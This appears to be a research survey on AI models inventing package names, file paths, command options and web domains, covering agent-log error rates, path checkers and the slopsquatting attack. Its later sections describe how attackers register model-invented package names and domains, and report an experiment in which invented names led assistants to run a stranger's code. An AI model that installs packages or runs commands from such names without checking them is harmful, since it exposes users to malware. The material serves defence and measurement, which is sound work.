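| State of the editor, such as no open file | 191 | 2.0% | 131 |
| Version of a dependency or of Python | 4 | 0.04% | 1 |

File and folder mismatches make up 43.3% of the bad calls, and missing modules or symbols another 41.9%. Not all of these are invented names. A script that imports the real package `numpy` fails if `numpy` isn't installed in that workspace. In another case, an agent wrote `from dvc import DVC`, and the package `dvc` was there but contained nothing called `DVC`. Both count as bad calls because they could not work in the agent's workspace. The 7.9% isn't comparable with the rates from the package experiments, which test whether a name exists anywhere.

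The malformed calls don't belong in a count of wrong names. In one example, an agent wanted to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the search tool took "100" as a file name. All 1,220 of these calls came from only 101 runs, about 12 each, so a few agents probably repeated the same mistake many times. Without the malformed calls, the overall rate would be 6.9%.

Wrong file and folder paths alone caused errors in 4,157 calls, or 3.4% of all calls, and about a quarter of the runs had at least one. The rate per path must be higher than 3.4%, since many calls don't name a path. Some wrong paths also go uncounted, because an agent gets no error when it creates a new file in the wrong folder.

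### The models behind the runs

The runs are old; the cloud company Nebius released them in 2024 as training material for agents. According to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, various open models produced them, and the later rounds relied mostly on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which the company had trained further on earlier runs. A comparison table in Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* lists the same two model families. An agent model that Nebius trained on the runs solved 19.2% of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench.

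Failed runs make up 81% of Shan's sample, close to their 83% share of the whole collection (66,647 of 80,036). The sample is therefore representative of those models' runs, but it doesn't resemble the work of an agent that usually succeeds. This has a moderate effect on the headline figure, which is that 43.9% of runs contained at least one bad call. The rate was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones. If an agent succeeded in 80% of its runs and those two rates stayed the same, 35% of its runs would contain a bad call.

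Some of the gap between failed and successful runs is due to length. Failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful ones 16, so the failed runs had more chances to go wrong. The rates per call were 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for successful ones.

The age of the models probably matters more. Shan and colleagues also ran SWE-agent with the newer Qwen3.8, and their detector, StateMirror, found a bad call in 79 of 475 runs (17%). In a separate test on 385 tasks, it flagged 50 of 3,829 calls (1.3%), and 46 of the 50 failed. The true rates are higher because the detector misses some bad calls. The tasks also differed from those in the older runs, where the rates were 43.9% of runs and 7.9% of calls, but I wouldn't expect missed calls alone to explain so large a difference.

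Stronger models still write wrong paths. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 40 tasks that involved files, email and calendars. Missing files or paths accounted for 59.5% of the failed file calls and 27.3% of the failed shell calls. These percentages don't measure how often calls fail, because they count only failed calls.

Wrong paths may no longer be the usual reason these models fail. *CLI-Universe* (2026) tests agents on command-line tasks and uses a language model to assign each failed run one main cause. Errors in carrying out the work, a class that covers much more than wrong paths, were the main cause of 16% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6, 23% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28 to 31% for two other models. Failure to verify the work properly was a more common cause for all four.

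### Guessing a path and reading one

A model can produce a file path from memory or copy it from something it has just read. If it lists the directory first, it can copy the exact path from the listing.

One of Shan's logs shows the difference. An agent working on the web framework Django tried to run tests from `django/db/models/fields/tests.py`. The guess was reasonable, since many projects keep tests beside the code they test, but the file didn't exist. After a warning about this, the agent looked through the test folders, found the real test runner, `tests/runtests.py`, and went on to fix the bug.

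Project layouts vary so much that agents can't reliably guess file paths from convention, and a private project may not appear in the training text at all. Agents that explore a project's files more should therefore do better. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), listing files made up 16.7% of tool calls in runs that met every requirement and 12.3% in the rest. This is weak support, because the comparison doesn't control for task difficulty.

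Models don't always use the information available to them. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe agents that tried to click a button they needed even though they could see that the page didn't have one. The researchers suspect that training for conversation encourages models to fill gaps with something plausible. Shan's categories don't separate paths that an agent guessed from paths that it had seen but got wrong, so we can't tell from the logs how much of the 3.4% comes from memory.

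### What an error message can correct

Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes, each from a bad call until the agent successfully ran the intended command. Recovery took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Nebius gives an average length of only about 8,000 tokens for successful runs and 15,000 for failed ones, so the 22,400 probably includes the earlier conversation, which the model processes again at every step.

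In 30.3% of the episodes, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. The abandoned command may not have caused the failure, since about four fifths of all runs failed and an agent can be right to drop a bad idea. The recovery figures also exclude calls that the file editor rejected, because agents rarely repeat the same editor command after an error. Those calls make up half of the bad calls and include most of the wrong paths.

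Visible errors seem to do limited harm to better agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of failed calls in successful and failed tasks, which suggests that the agents usually recovered. But nearly all of those calls went to a single business platform, and few would have involved guessing where a file was.

Mistakes that produce no error message are harder to correct. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found that most failures of command-line coding agents came from mistaken beliefs, typically began within the first few steps, and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. A path that exists but leads to the wrong file can cause this kind of failure, because the agent can open the file without getting an error. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), agents never located the file that needed changing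 in 35 to 40% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, and in failed runs they spent as long exploring wrong files as right ones. Similarly, in the Nebius collection, the agent opened at least one correct file in 83% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones.

Models can also ignore a message they have received. Zhang and colleagues froze runs at points where the record already showed that an earlier action had failed, then asked 13 models, all now old, for the next step. Depending on the model, between 7 and 40% of those steps clearly contradicted the record. The rate was 32.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and 37.1% for Llama-3.1-70B, the two models that Nebius later trained further. The researchers had chosen situations in which agents tend to go wrong, and a language model judged the answers, so these figures do not represent rates in ordinary use.

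Unlike a coding agent, a chatbot without access to files can't list a directory or test a path, so the user receives its first guess. If the path fails, the error message appears on the user's screen, and the model receives it only if the user pastes it into the chat. Sometimes a wrong path produces no error message. For example, an examiner who filters a list of files by a wrong path gets an empty result.

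The agents' 7.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot gives a wrong path. It includes many attempts that the agent soon corrected, and it would have been higher if the agents had been unable to inspect the file system. A chatbot could do better or worse than the agents depending on what the user asks, because a standard Windows folder appears in a great deal of training text, while a small project's layout may appear in none.

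### Path claims in project instruction files

Some errors occur without any guessing, because people write down wrong paths or move files after writing down the right ones. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, measured such errors in the instruction files that developers keep for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. These files often list the main folders and their contents, and agents load them at the start of each session.

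The files contain text written by people as well as by models. About 25% of them first entered the project in a change with a visible trace of a coding agent, and agents may have helped with others without leaving a trace. The researchers couldn't find 4.9% of the paths in files with a trace, about the same as the 5.5% in files without one.

Ghimire and Damian extracted 41,090 path claims from the files of more than 3,000 open-source projects and looked for each path in the project. They did the same with the READMEs, the introductions that projects write for human readers:

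| | Instruction files | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Path claims | 41,090 | 1,857 |
| Not found | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| Share of missing paths that were real errors | 42% | 29% |
| Estimated real errors | 2.2% | 3.5% |

The estimates come from a review of 300 missing paths, for which a language model proposed labels and the first author made the final decisions. Most of the missing paths were legitimate, including examples, paths on the reader's own machine, and files that exist only after the project is built. Treating every failed lookup as an error would therefore have been wrong more often than right. In projects with path claims in both kinds of document, the error rates were about 2.1% and 3.3%, which Ghimire and Damian consider similar.

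They also replayed each project's history to see when the errors arose. About 44% of the real errors were stale paths. The other 56%, or a little over 1% of all path claims, had never been correct. Some of these look invented. Others described a planned layout that nobody had built, and one gave `skill.md` for a file called `SKILL.md`, which would work on most Windows machines but not on most Linux ones.

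Half of the stale paths that the researchers could date went stale within 20 days of being written, perhaps because developers write these files while still reorganising the code. Developers usually corrected a stale path in the same change that moved the file, or else left it for a long time. Paths still uncorrected when the data ended had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

A few wrong paths in every hundred is therefore normal for documents whose authors could look at the project. This rate isn't directly comparable to the agents' 3.4%, which is a share of all calls. But an agent can copy a path exactly from an instruction file and still be wrong because the file is out of date, so it is safer to take paths from a directory listing.

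### Invalid commands and options

The logs that Shan and colleagues studied contain almost no invented options for ordinary programs. The study has no category for that mistake, and only four bad calls fell under commands, tests and software versions. Fixing Python code probably requires few unusual commands.

A network-testing prototype from early 2025 made far more errors. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, recorded six runs in which OpenAI's o1 planned the work and GPT-4o wrote the commands, 35.9% of which were invalid. The models are several generations old and the tools were specialised, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

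It also covers more than invented options. A command counted as invalid if the program wasn't installed, if an option was wrong or missing, or if a value was obviously unusable, such as a folder that didn't exist or a placeholder that the model hadn't filled in. GPT-4o invented options, including `--dev eth1` to choose a network card. It also left out required options and got formats wrong, for example by putting a comma instead of a space between two host names. Some of these mistakes passed the program's own checks and produced network errors, which misled the model about the cause.

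*PentestEval* (2025), a security benchmark, likewise attributes most failed command-line attempts to invalid parameters and unsupported combinations of options. Neither work gives a separate rate for options that don't exist. Tests of command checkers don't give one either. For example, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests a shell command checker on invalid options that the researchers made by altering valid commands.

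An agent can look up most options by running the program with `--help`, just as it can check paths by listing a directory. A chatbot user can do the same, but should read the option's description as well as check that it exists, because an answer can give a real option with the wrong meaning. For example, an answer might confuse Linux, where `netstat -p` shows the program behind each connection, with Windows, where `-p` selects a network protocol.

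## What happens when strangers register the invented names

Anyone with an email address can turn an invented package name into a real one by publishing a package under that name on PyPI or npm. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

A suggested name can also belong to unrelated software published without malicious intent, as `pywfm` does. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had just listed as model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files, although the tool for that is `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package formats plain-text tables and was last released in November 2012.

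### The term and the first demonstrations

Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting, an older attack in which someone registers a misspelling of a popular package name and waits for people to type it by mistake. In slopsquatting the mistake comes from a model, but the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model or contact the victim.

According to Gooding (2025), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" and Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-tracking site Ecosyste.ms, popularised it. Nesbitt called the practice "the AI brother of typosquatting" in a definition that Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

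The idea of registering invented names is about two years older than the word for it. Lanyado (2023) warned in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* that attackers could spread harmful packages under names ChatGPT had invented. Lanyado later recalled in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that almost 30% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 457 programming questions recommended at least one invented package.

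Lanyado then tested whether anyone would install such a package. Models kept producing the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. The AI company Hugging Face did have a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`, but it came in a package named `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, along with a dummy package to show how many downloads came from automatic scanners. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports over 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads from December 2023 to March 2024 and notes that it is unclear what caused them.

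Neither figure measures how many people followed a model's advice. Someone who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed the wrong install command without asking a model, and a company's automatic build system can download the same package hundreds of times. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba's installation instructions for its GraphTranslator software also contained the wrong command, so everyone who followed them would have downloaded Lanyado's package.

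*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes how Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered `react-codeshift` on npm before an attacker could. The name blends those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced it to 47 model-written "skills", which are instruction files for AI agents, that someone had added to a GitHub project on 17 October 2025. Other people copied the files, and by January 2026 the name had spread to 237 projects without any model having to repeat it.

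The package was empty and harmed nobody. It had about 74 downloads on its first day and 12 over the next five days. Eriksen's other placeholder packages typically had 60 to 100 on the first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none, so almost all of the early downloads were automatic. Eriksen plausibly attributes the remaining 12 to agents that followed the instructions, but the counts don't show who ran the command, and a couple of users could account for all 12.

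Models aren't the only source of unclaimed names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen found that the official documentation of MikroORM, a database library, included instructions to run a package that nobody had published.

### How many invented names gain an owner

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* follows up on the 2,282 names that five models invented in April 2026. By 7 November, someone had registered 25 of them (1.1%).

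On 29 April Churilov sent a list of the 104 names that all five models had invented to the security staff of PyPI and to Socket, a security company. The next day the list went into the project's public files by mistake, and it stayed there until November. If publishing a list attracts attackers, they should have registered a larger share of these 104 names than of the other 2,178. They registered 1 of the 104 (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 (1.1%).

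Names that every model invents may be unusual in other ways, so Churilov's main test compared these published names with unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, matched for frequency and length. Strangers had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to one 2.5 points higher.

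The study was too small to find a modest effect. The smallest rise it had an 80% chance of detecting was from 1% to about 10.5%. Even if publication had tripled the registration rate from 1% to 3%, there was about a 7% chance that none of the 87 names would be registered. The list may also have reached few attackers, since Churilov could trace only 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the project. The result makes a rush to register published names unlikely at that level of exposure, but it can't show what would happen if a list circulated widely.

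### Why a registration doesn't show intent

One of the 25 registered names had certainly carried malware, and npm had replaced that package with its own placeholder. Another led to an empty package that its publisher described as a name reservation. A third, the only registered name from the published list, which Churilov had also printed in the paper, led to a package with no code. The packages under the other 22 names contain files that Churilov did not inspect.

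Some of those 22 may be attacks, others may be reservations by researchers or companies, and some are probably ordinary new software. PyPI and npm together list about five million names, and the developers who add to them follow the same naming conventions as the models. The study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had invented, so it can't show whether 1.1% is higher than chance.

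Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models suggested in 2026 but attackers had already used for malware that PyPI or npm had removed. These names are in addition to the 2,282, because packages had existed under them before the models ran. npm now holds 13 of them itself, so anyone who installs one gets a harmless placeholder. The overlap doesn't prove that the attackers consulted a model, because typosquatters look for names close to real ones and models often produce such names by mistake.

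Registering an invented name can also interfere with attempts to improve models. The training method in *LLM Ghostbusters* looks names up in a package registry to decide which ones the model should stop producing. If an attacker has already registered a name, the lookup marks it as valid, and the model isn't trained to avoid it.

### Invented web domains

Attackers can put fake login pages on invented domains. The addresses that Unit 42 drew from two small models concerned 913 brands and yielded about 250,000 unregistered domains. Unit 42 then watched for new registrations and published six cases in which an attacker had used one of the domains:

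| What the domain imitated | Registered after the models produced it | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| National postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Stole card, bank and identity details |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | Re-registered the domain; no further details |
| Sports betting operator | 40 days | Copied the site for users in Bangladesh |
| Another betting operator | 45 days | Same attacker, same design |
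| National postal service | 51 days | Offered a malicious Android app |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months *before* | Stole company logins |

These were real attacks, but nothing in the cases shows that an attacker got the domain from a model or that a chatbot sent anyone to it. Most of the domains combine a brand with a word such as "login", "app" or "business", a pattern long used for fake sites. In the first case, the attacker built the fake site with an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 infers that the domain also came from a model, but the files it recovered show only that the assistant helped with the code.

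The case of the bank in the Emirates is evidence that an attacker and a chatbot can come up with the same name by coincidence. Unit 42 states that both models came out before the attackers registered their domains, but this attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025, and the second model dates from June 2025. The attacker must have thought of the name without that model's help. Someone who follows a chatbot's link to the site faces the same danger whether or not the attacker got the name from a chatbot.

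The six cases among 250,000 domains can't be used to calculate a rate, because Unit 42 published examples rather than a full count. Unit 42 also didn't compare the models' domains with a list made by attaching common words to brand names, which might have predicted as many attacks. Its parent company sells web filters and has an interest in presenting the threat as new. But Unit 42 is right that a filter that relies on past reports will miss a domain registered that morning, because the domain has no record of abuse.

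### Attacks reported in 2025 and 2026

Joseph Spracklen, who led the first large experiment on invented package names, told IT Brew in spring 2025 that no attacks using such names had been confirmed, although people were almost certainly trying (*Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations*). Later reports have described two large npm campaigns as slopsquatting, the term for these attacks.

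The first, which Koi Security (2025) discovered and named PhantomRaven, involved 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The packages collected email addresses and details of the computers that installed them. Koi Security claims that the person behind it chose names that models invent, but doesn't show a model producing any of them. A typical example is `unused-imports`, where the real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. People can make that mistake without a model, because ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, lets them leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in its older settings format.

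Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages, published between November 2025 and February 2026. Many of their names also drop the first part of a real package's name. After Misal and Raj published their findings, the packages' author told them the work was security research meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Koi Security had reported stolen credentials, but Misal and Raj found no sign that the packages had taken passwords or other secrets. They still objected that the packages gathered far more data than a test needed and were not labelled as research. Real users lost some private information, but the motive is disputed and the link to models is a guess.

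Later accounts leave out much of that doubt. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) presents `unused-imports` as a name confirmed to have been invented by a model, and says the package still had new victims in early 2026, with about 233 downloads a week. By then npm had replaced the package with a placeholder, so those downloads could not have infected anyone.

The second campaign was plainly malicious. In August 2026 someone published hundreds of npm packages that installed programs for stealing data and controlling the victim's computer. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes the names to AI in its title, but its text says only that they "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Its researcher Paul McCarty used the same wording in The Hacker News (2026). Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly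 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names assembled from recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later) and doesn't mention names invented by models. One package had a name similar to `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`, which few models would suggest.

Researchers have also shown that the method can work against AI assistants that act for their users. In July, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported an experiment, not an attack on the public, in which invented names led popular assistants to run a stranger's code.

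No published report appears to identify a person who installed malware because a model had invented the package's name. The closest case is the malicious npm package in Churilov's count, which appeared after the model had invented its name, but nobody knows whether it had any victims. Such cases would be hard to recognise because an investigator who finds a harmful package on a computer can seldom tell whether the user mistyped a name, copied it from a web page or got it from a chatbot.

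### Rare so far, but cheap to attempt

The average risk from a single package name in an answer seems small. If 4% of the names are invented and strangers register 1.1% of those within six months, about 1 mention in 2,300 will lead to a newly registered package. If the one known malicious package is the only one, about 1 mention in 57,000 will lead to a malicious package. The true risk could be anywhere between these figures because nobody inspected 22 of the packages. The calculation also assumes that attackers register rare and common inventions equally often.

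An attacker would have good reason to register the invented names that several models share. The five models mentioned each of the 104 shared names 26 times on average in 199,840 answers. At that rate, a chatbot service that received a million similar questions a day would give out each name about 130 times a day. Registration costs nothing, and one package could reach users of several companies' models. Low attack numbers so far are weak evidence about next year because they depend on what attackers have chosen to do.

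Package registries make some of the invented names unavailable. Socket reviewed the 18 npm names on Churilov's original list and found that outsiders could register 12. PyPI's security staff received more than a hundred names and reported that PyPI's rules left only 41 open to registration. These limits reduce the number of names attackers can use, but one that works is enough for an attack.

Old answers are riskier than new ones because strangers have had more time to register the invented names. Among the unpublished names that strangers registered, the median delay was 89 days from the start of the count. By coincidence, `react-codeshift` also spent 89 days in public instruction files before Eriksen claimed it. An install command saved in a team's notes can therefore be harmless when someone first tries it and dangerous a few months later.

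## How well the checks work when tested

A program can check a name or path by looking it up in a package registry, on a web server or on the user's machine. A model can also judge from memory whether the name is real. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on code, shell commands and links. Lookups generally do better where there is a source to check against. But every score depends on the test set, and a check that scores very well on a benchmark can still give mostly false alarms in everyday use.

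### A checker for shell commands

In *Look Before You Leap*, Asaad Althoubi tests a checker that inspects Linux shell commands before they run. The checker has the Bash shell parse the command without executing it, which exposes errors such as an unclosed quotation mark. It then looks for the named program on the machine and compares each option with a list taken from that program's help text and manual page. It couldn't extract any options for about 9% of programs, and for those it accepts any option.

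The test set has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 are valid examples from tldr, a collection of short command guides. Althoubi made the rest by altering valid commands to produce equal numbers of four kinds of error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option (with two dashes) and an invalid short option.

The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program-name checks caught every syntax and program-name error, which together made up half of all errors, and gave no false alarms. The option check caught 91.6% of the invalid options and caused all 198 false alarms. In each case, the program accepts the option, but the checker had not found it in the help text. For example, `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, which a checker could easily miss.

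The perfect scores are weak evidence, because Althoubi used the same two lookups to confirm that the altered commands were invalid. Invalid options were also judged against the programs' own help text, so the checker missed few of them except where it had no list of options. Real mistakes may be harder to catch. Althoubi also tested the checker on 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all were valid, so they don't show how many real errors it would find.

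### Why precision falls when errors are rare

The checker's precision in this test was 97.5%, meaning that nearly all the commands it flagged were bad. But 80% of the commands in the test were bad to begin with. Suppose instead that a model writes 1,000 commands and 50 of them are bad:

precision = (0.958 × 50) / (0.958 × 50 + 0.100 × 950) ≈ 48 / (48 + 95) ≈ 34%

About two out of three warnings would then be false alarms, even though the checker is as good as before. A pass would still be useful, because only about two of the 857 unflagged commands would be bad, compared with one in twenty before the check.

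Althoubi also tested less strict versions of the checker. With the same 50 bad commands in 1,000, and the same mix of errors as in the benchmark, they would give these results:

| Version | Bad commands caught | Good commands flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 48 | 95 | 34% |
| Skips options with one dash and several letters | 48 | 67 | 42% |
| Checks only long options | 37 | 22 | 63% |
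| Checks only syntax and program names | 25 | 0 | 100% |

In the test, the second version reduced false alarms without missing more errors, but only because none of the errors had that form. Some real programs use such options, including `find` with `-name`, and this version would miss any that a model invented for them.

The last version gives no false alarms, but it would miss every invented option. Althoubi suggests blocking a command when the syntax or program name is wrong and only warning when an option looks wrong. That seems sensible for an agent that runs hundreds of commands. Someone checking three commands from a chatbot can look up each flagged option in the manual.

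None of these versions can check whether a real option does what the answer claims. Althoubi found a similar problem with instructions for editing code. When an instruction used line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit went to the wrong place in 99.1% of trials. When an instruction used a function name, 12.7% of edits changed a different function with the same name. An existence check would have missed these errors because the line or function existed in each case.

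### A checker for paths and imports in a project

StateMirror, the detector that Shan and colleagues built for coding agents, checks names against the project the agent is working in. Before each command or piece of code runs, StateMirror reads it and lists the conditions it needs to work. For `python reproduce.py`, a file called `reproduce.py` must exist in the current folder. For a command that creates a file, only the folder has to exist. StateMirror checks these conditions without changing anything. If it can't tell whether one of them is true, it lets the action through.

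The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four agent systems. People had judged 1,401 of these actions to be bad because the actions relied on false assumptions about the project. StateMirror caught 1,011 of the bad actions (72% recall) and wrongly flagged 64 of the other 1,107, so 94% of the actions it flagged were bad (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.817.

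The check caught 74% of the bad file paths, 70% of the bad imports and 80% of the missing functions and other symbols. It mostly missed errors because it failed to extract a name from the code or command. It also doesn't check many command options. The false alarms mostly involved files that the program would have created while running, or text that only looked like a path.

The 64 false alarms amount to 5.8% of the sound actions, but these were unusually difficult cases because the researchers had collected actions that seemed to have failed. The same rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most actions are sound. It would have produced more than 200 false alarms in the live runs described earlier, but only 4 of StateMirror's 50 warnings there were wrong. A calculation like the one for shell commands should therefore use a false alarm rate measured on ordinary cases.

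StateMirror missed a larger share of errors in successful runs, where its recall was 53%. More of the errors in those runs depended on what happened while a program was running. Its precision there was 98.9%, but 95% of the actions in that test were bad, so flagging every action would have given 95% precision.

#### Models as judges of the same actions

Shan and colleagues gave the same 2,508 actions to three language models and asked which ones were bad. Qwen3.7 Plus had the best F1 score, 0.604. It caught 53% of the bad actions, and 69% of the actions it flagged were bad. The models took a median of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action, while StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds.

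F1 scores can be misleading when bad cases are common. Flagging every action in this test would give an F1 score of about 0.72, higher than any of the three models achieved. Precision and recall are more informative here, and StateMirror was better on both. The models worked only from a summary of the project and could not look anything up. A model that could list the folders might do much better, but it would then be using lookups too.

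#### Whether the warnings help

When StateMirror blocked a faulty action in live runs, the agent's first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases. Across 79 tasks with at least one warning, blocking reduced the agent's working time by 15.8% and the text it processed by 11.8%.

The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without the checker. The checker only saved time, because the agent could usually correct its mistakes using the error messages. A chatbot user might gain more from the checker, since the chatbot doesn't receive those messages.

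### Checking functions inside real packages

A package can exist but lack the function that an answer calls. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that look for such errors by reading code without running it. The tools were Mypy and Pyright, which programmers already use to find mistakes in Python, and one that the researchers wrote, which compares calls with the documentation built into each library.

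Six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open ones, wrote code for three sets of tasks that required libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used a function, argument or other feature that didn't exist. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of these errors, depending on the model and the tasks.

Pyright usually found the most errors, but it also flagged a lot of working code. Its precision for errors of any kind ranged from 28% to 95%. The researchers also asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether the code would run, and it found between 6% and 73% of all errors.

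Python settles many details only when a program runs, so reading the code can't reveal every error. After reviewing errors by hand, Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimated that even an ideal tool that checks code without running it could find only 48.5 to 77% of them. Running the code in a safe environment would find more, but only in the parts of the program that the test run reaches.

### Package names and their aliases

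Hillah and colleagues tested a PyPI lookup for invented package names on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. They had used the same lookup to decide which names were invented, so its 100% precision and recall were almost guaranteed. They acknowledge this and don't count the result as evidence that the lookup works well.

Whether the program looks up the install name or the import name matters more. Hillah and colleagues matched the two with a table of 15 common pairs, such as `cv2` and `opencv-python`, and found that every package in the 1,134 pieces of code for everyday tasks was real. Without the table, the lookup would have flagged only `cv2` and `dateutil`. Its precision would have been zero, because the models had invented no packages and every warning would have been false.

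*Names Can Hurt* shows how much this preparation matters. Its first program searched the whole answer and mistook ordinary English words and abbreviations such as `np` for package names, and 79% of requests ended with at least one flagged name. The share fell to 57% when the program read only the code, and to 30% after the researchers added a table of 24 import names and corrected a software mismatch. The three versions ran on overlapping but different sets of requests, so the exact gains are uncertain.

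Even the final version probably flagged some correct code. *Names Can Hurt* lists `pkg-resources` among the names that don't exist, but `pkg_resources` is a real module that comes with the package `setuptools`. A short table of aliases covers the most popular cases but leaves out many others.

### Using metadata to flag registered packages

Because an existence check passes any registered name, some detectors also look at a package's metadata, such as its age and its links.

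The detector in *Names Can Hurt* sends every package it finds on PyPI to a classifier that uses ten features of the name and metadata. Two of them, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, account for 82% of the classifier's total feature importance. A rule that flags any package with no maintainers or no GitHub link did as well as the classifier, with an average F1 score of 0.99 compared with 0.98. But the test set for each model had only 2 to 12 bad names, so neither score is reliable.

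The researchers did not inspect the packages behind the 90 flags for names that existed on PyPI, so it is unknown how many of those flags were justified. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of them. Many of those 36 may have been false alarms, because `import PIL` is the correct way to import the image library Pillow in Python.

These false alarms came partly from a safety rule. The detector consults its table of import names only when PyPI has no package under the name in the code. Without this rule, an attacker could register a package called `cv2`, and the detector would accept it because the table links that name to `opencv-python`, which is trustworthy. But the rule also means the detector can't use the table when a real import name happens to match some other package.

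Hillah and colleagues similarly used metadata to flag packages that were new and named no author. This added ten warnings, all about two packages. Some of the test requests had named these packages, so the models were only repeating the names. The researchers did not find either package to be harmful, and both may be legitimate new projects.

That test counted all ten extra warnings as errors because PyPI listed the names, so precision fell from 95.6% to 91.5%. A metadata check can't do well in a test that treats every registered name as good. A fair test would need people to inspect the packages and decide which were harmful or unsuitable.

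Metadata checks have two other weaknesses. Every legitimate new package looks suspicious at first because it has little history, and an attacker who knows the rule can pass the check by adding an author's name and a GitHub link. Hillah and colleagues give a package that looks suspicious only a 30% chance of being bad, which is their own estimate, not a measured rate. They suggest that a person review it, which seems about right for such weak evidence.

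### Asking a model whether a name is real

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models can recognise invented package names. They took real and invented Python names from earlier answers and asked four models whether each was a valid package. The models judged names from their own answers and from those of other models:

| Model | Own names: precision | Own names: recall | Others' names: precision | Others' names: recall |
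|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

CodeLlama accepted most names, including invented ones. The other three models did fairly well, which means that a model can write an invented name and then reject it when asked directly whether the package exists. This can happen because writing an install command only requires a plausible name.

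Scores like these are less useful when invented names are rare. Suppose a model rejects 89% of the invented names and 11% of the real ones. If 40 of 1,000 names are invented, it will reject 36 of them and 106 real ones, so only 25% of the names it rejects will be invented. A lookup in PyPI takes less than a second and doesn't have this problem.

The same applies to newer judges. *Delulu* (2026) asks models whether code that fills a gap in a program contains something invented, using equal numbers of good and bad pieces. The stronger half of the models had a precision of at least 93.4%, and the paper calls precision the important property for a tool that warns developers. But if only one piece in 20 were bad, a precision of 93.4% would fall to about 43%, and the highest precision in the test, 98.6%, would fall to about 79%. The judges also missed between 6% and 28% of the bad code.

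#### Asking the model to correct itself

Spracklen and colleagues also had two models check and revise their own answers. If a model labelled one of its packages invalid, they prompted it to answer again without that package, up to five times. DeepSeek's rate of invented names fell only from 16.1% to 13.0%, and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 25.5%.

CodeLlama's result is easy to explain because it seldom detected invented names. DeepSeek's is more surprising. If it had deleted every name it rejected, and had judged them as accurately as in the first test, its rate would have dropped to roughly 5%. Instead, it had to generate a new answer, which gave it another chance to invent something. Deleting the rejected names would also have removed about a fifth of its real suggestions.

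Self-correction may help more when the user has supplied a false name. When Djire and colleagues planted invented package names in their requests, the rate of invented names in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points. Self-correction and retrieval did better than methods that only change how a model picks its next piece of text, but the rates remained very high. In Ruby, the worst of the four languages, between 81 and 95% of the packages were invented.

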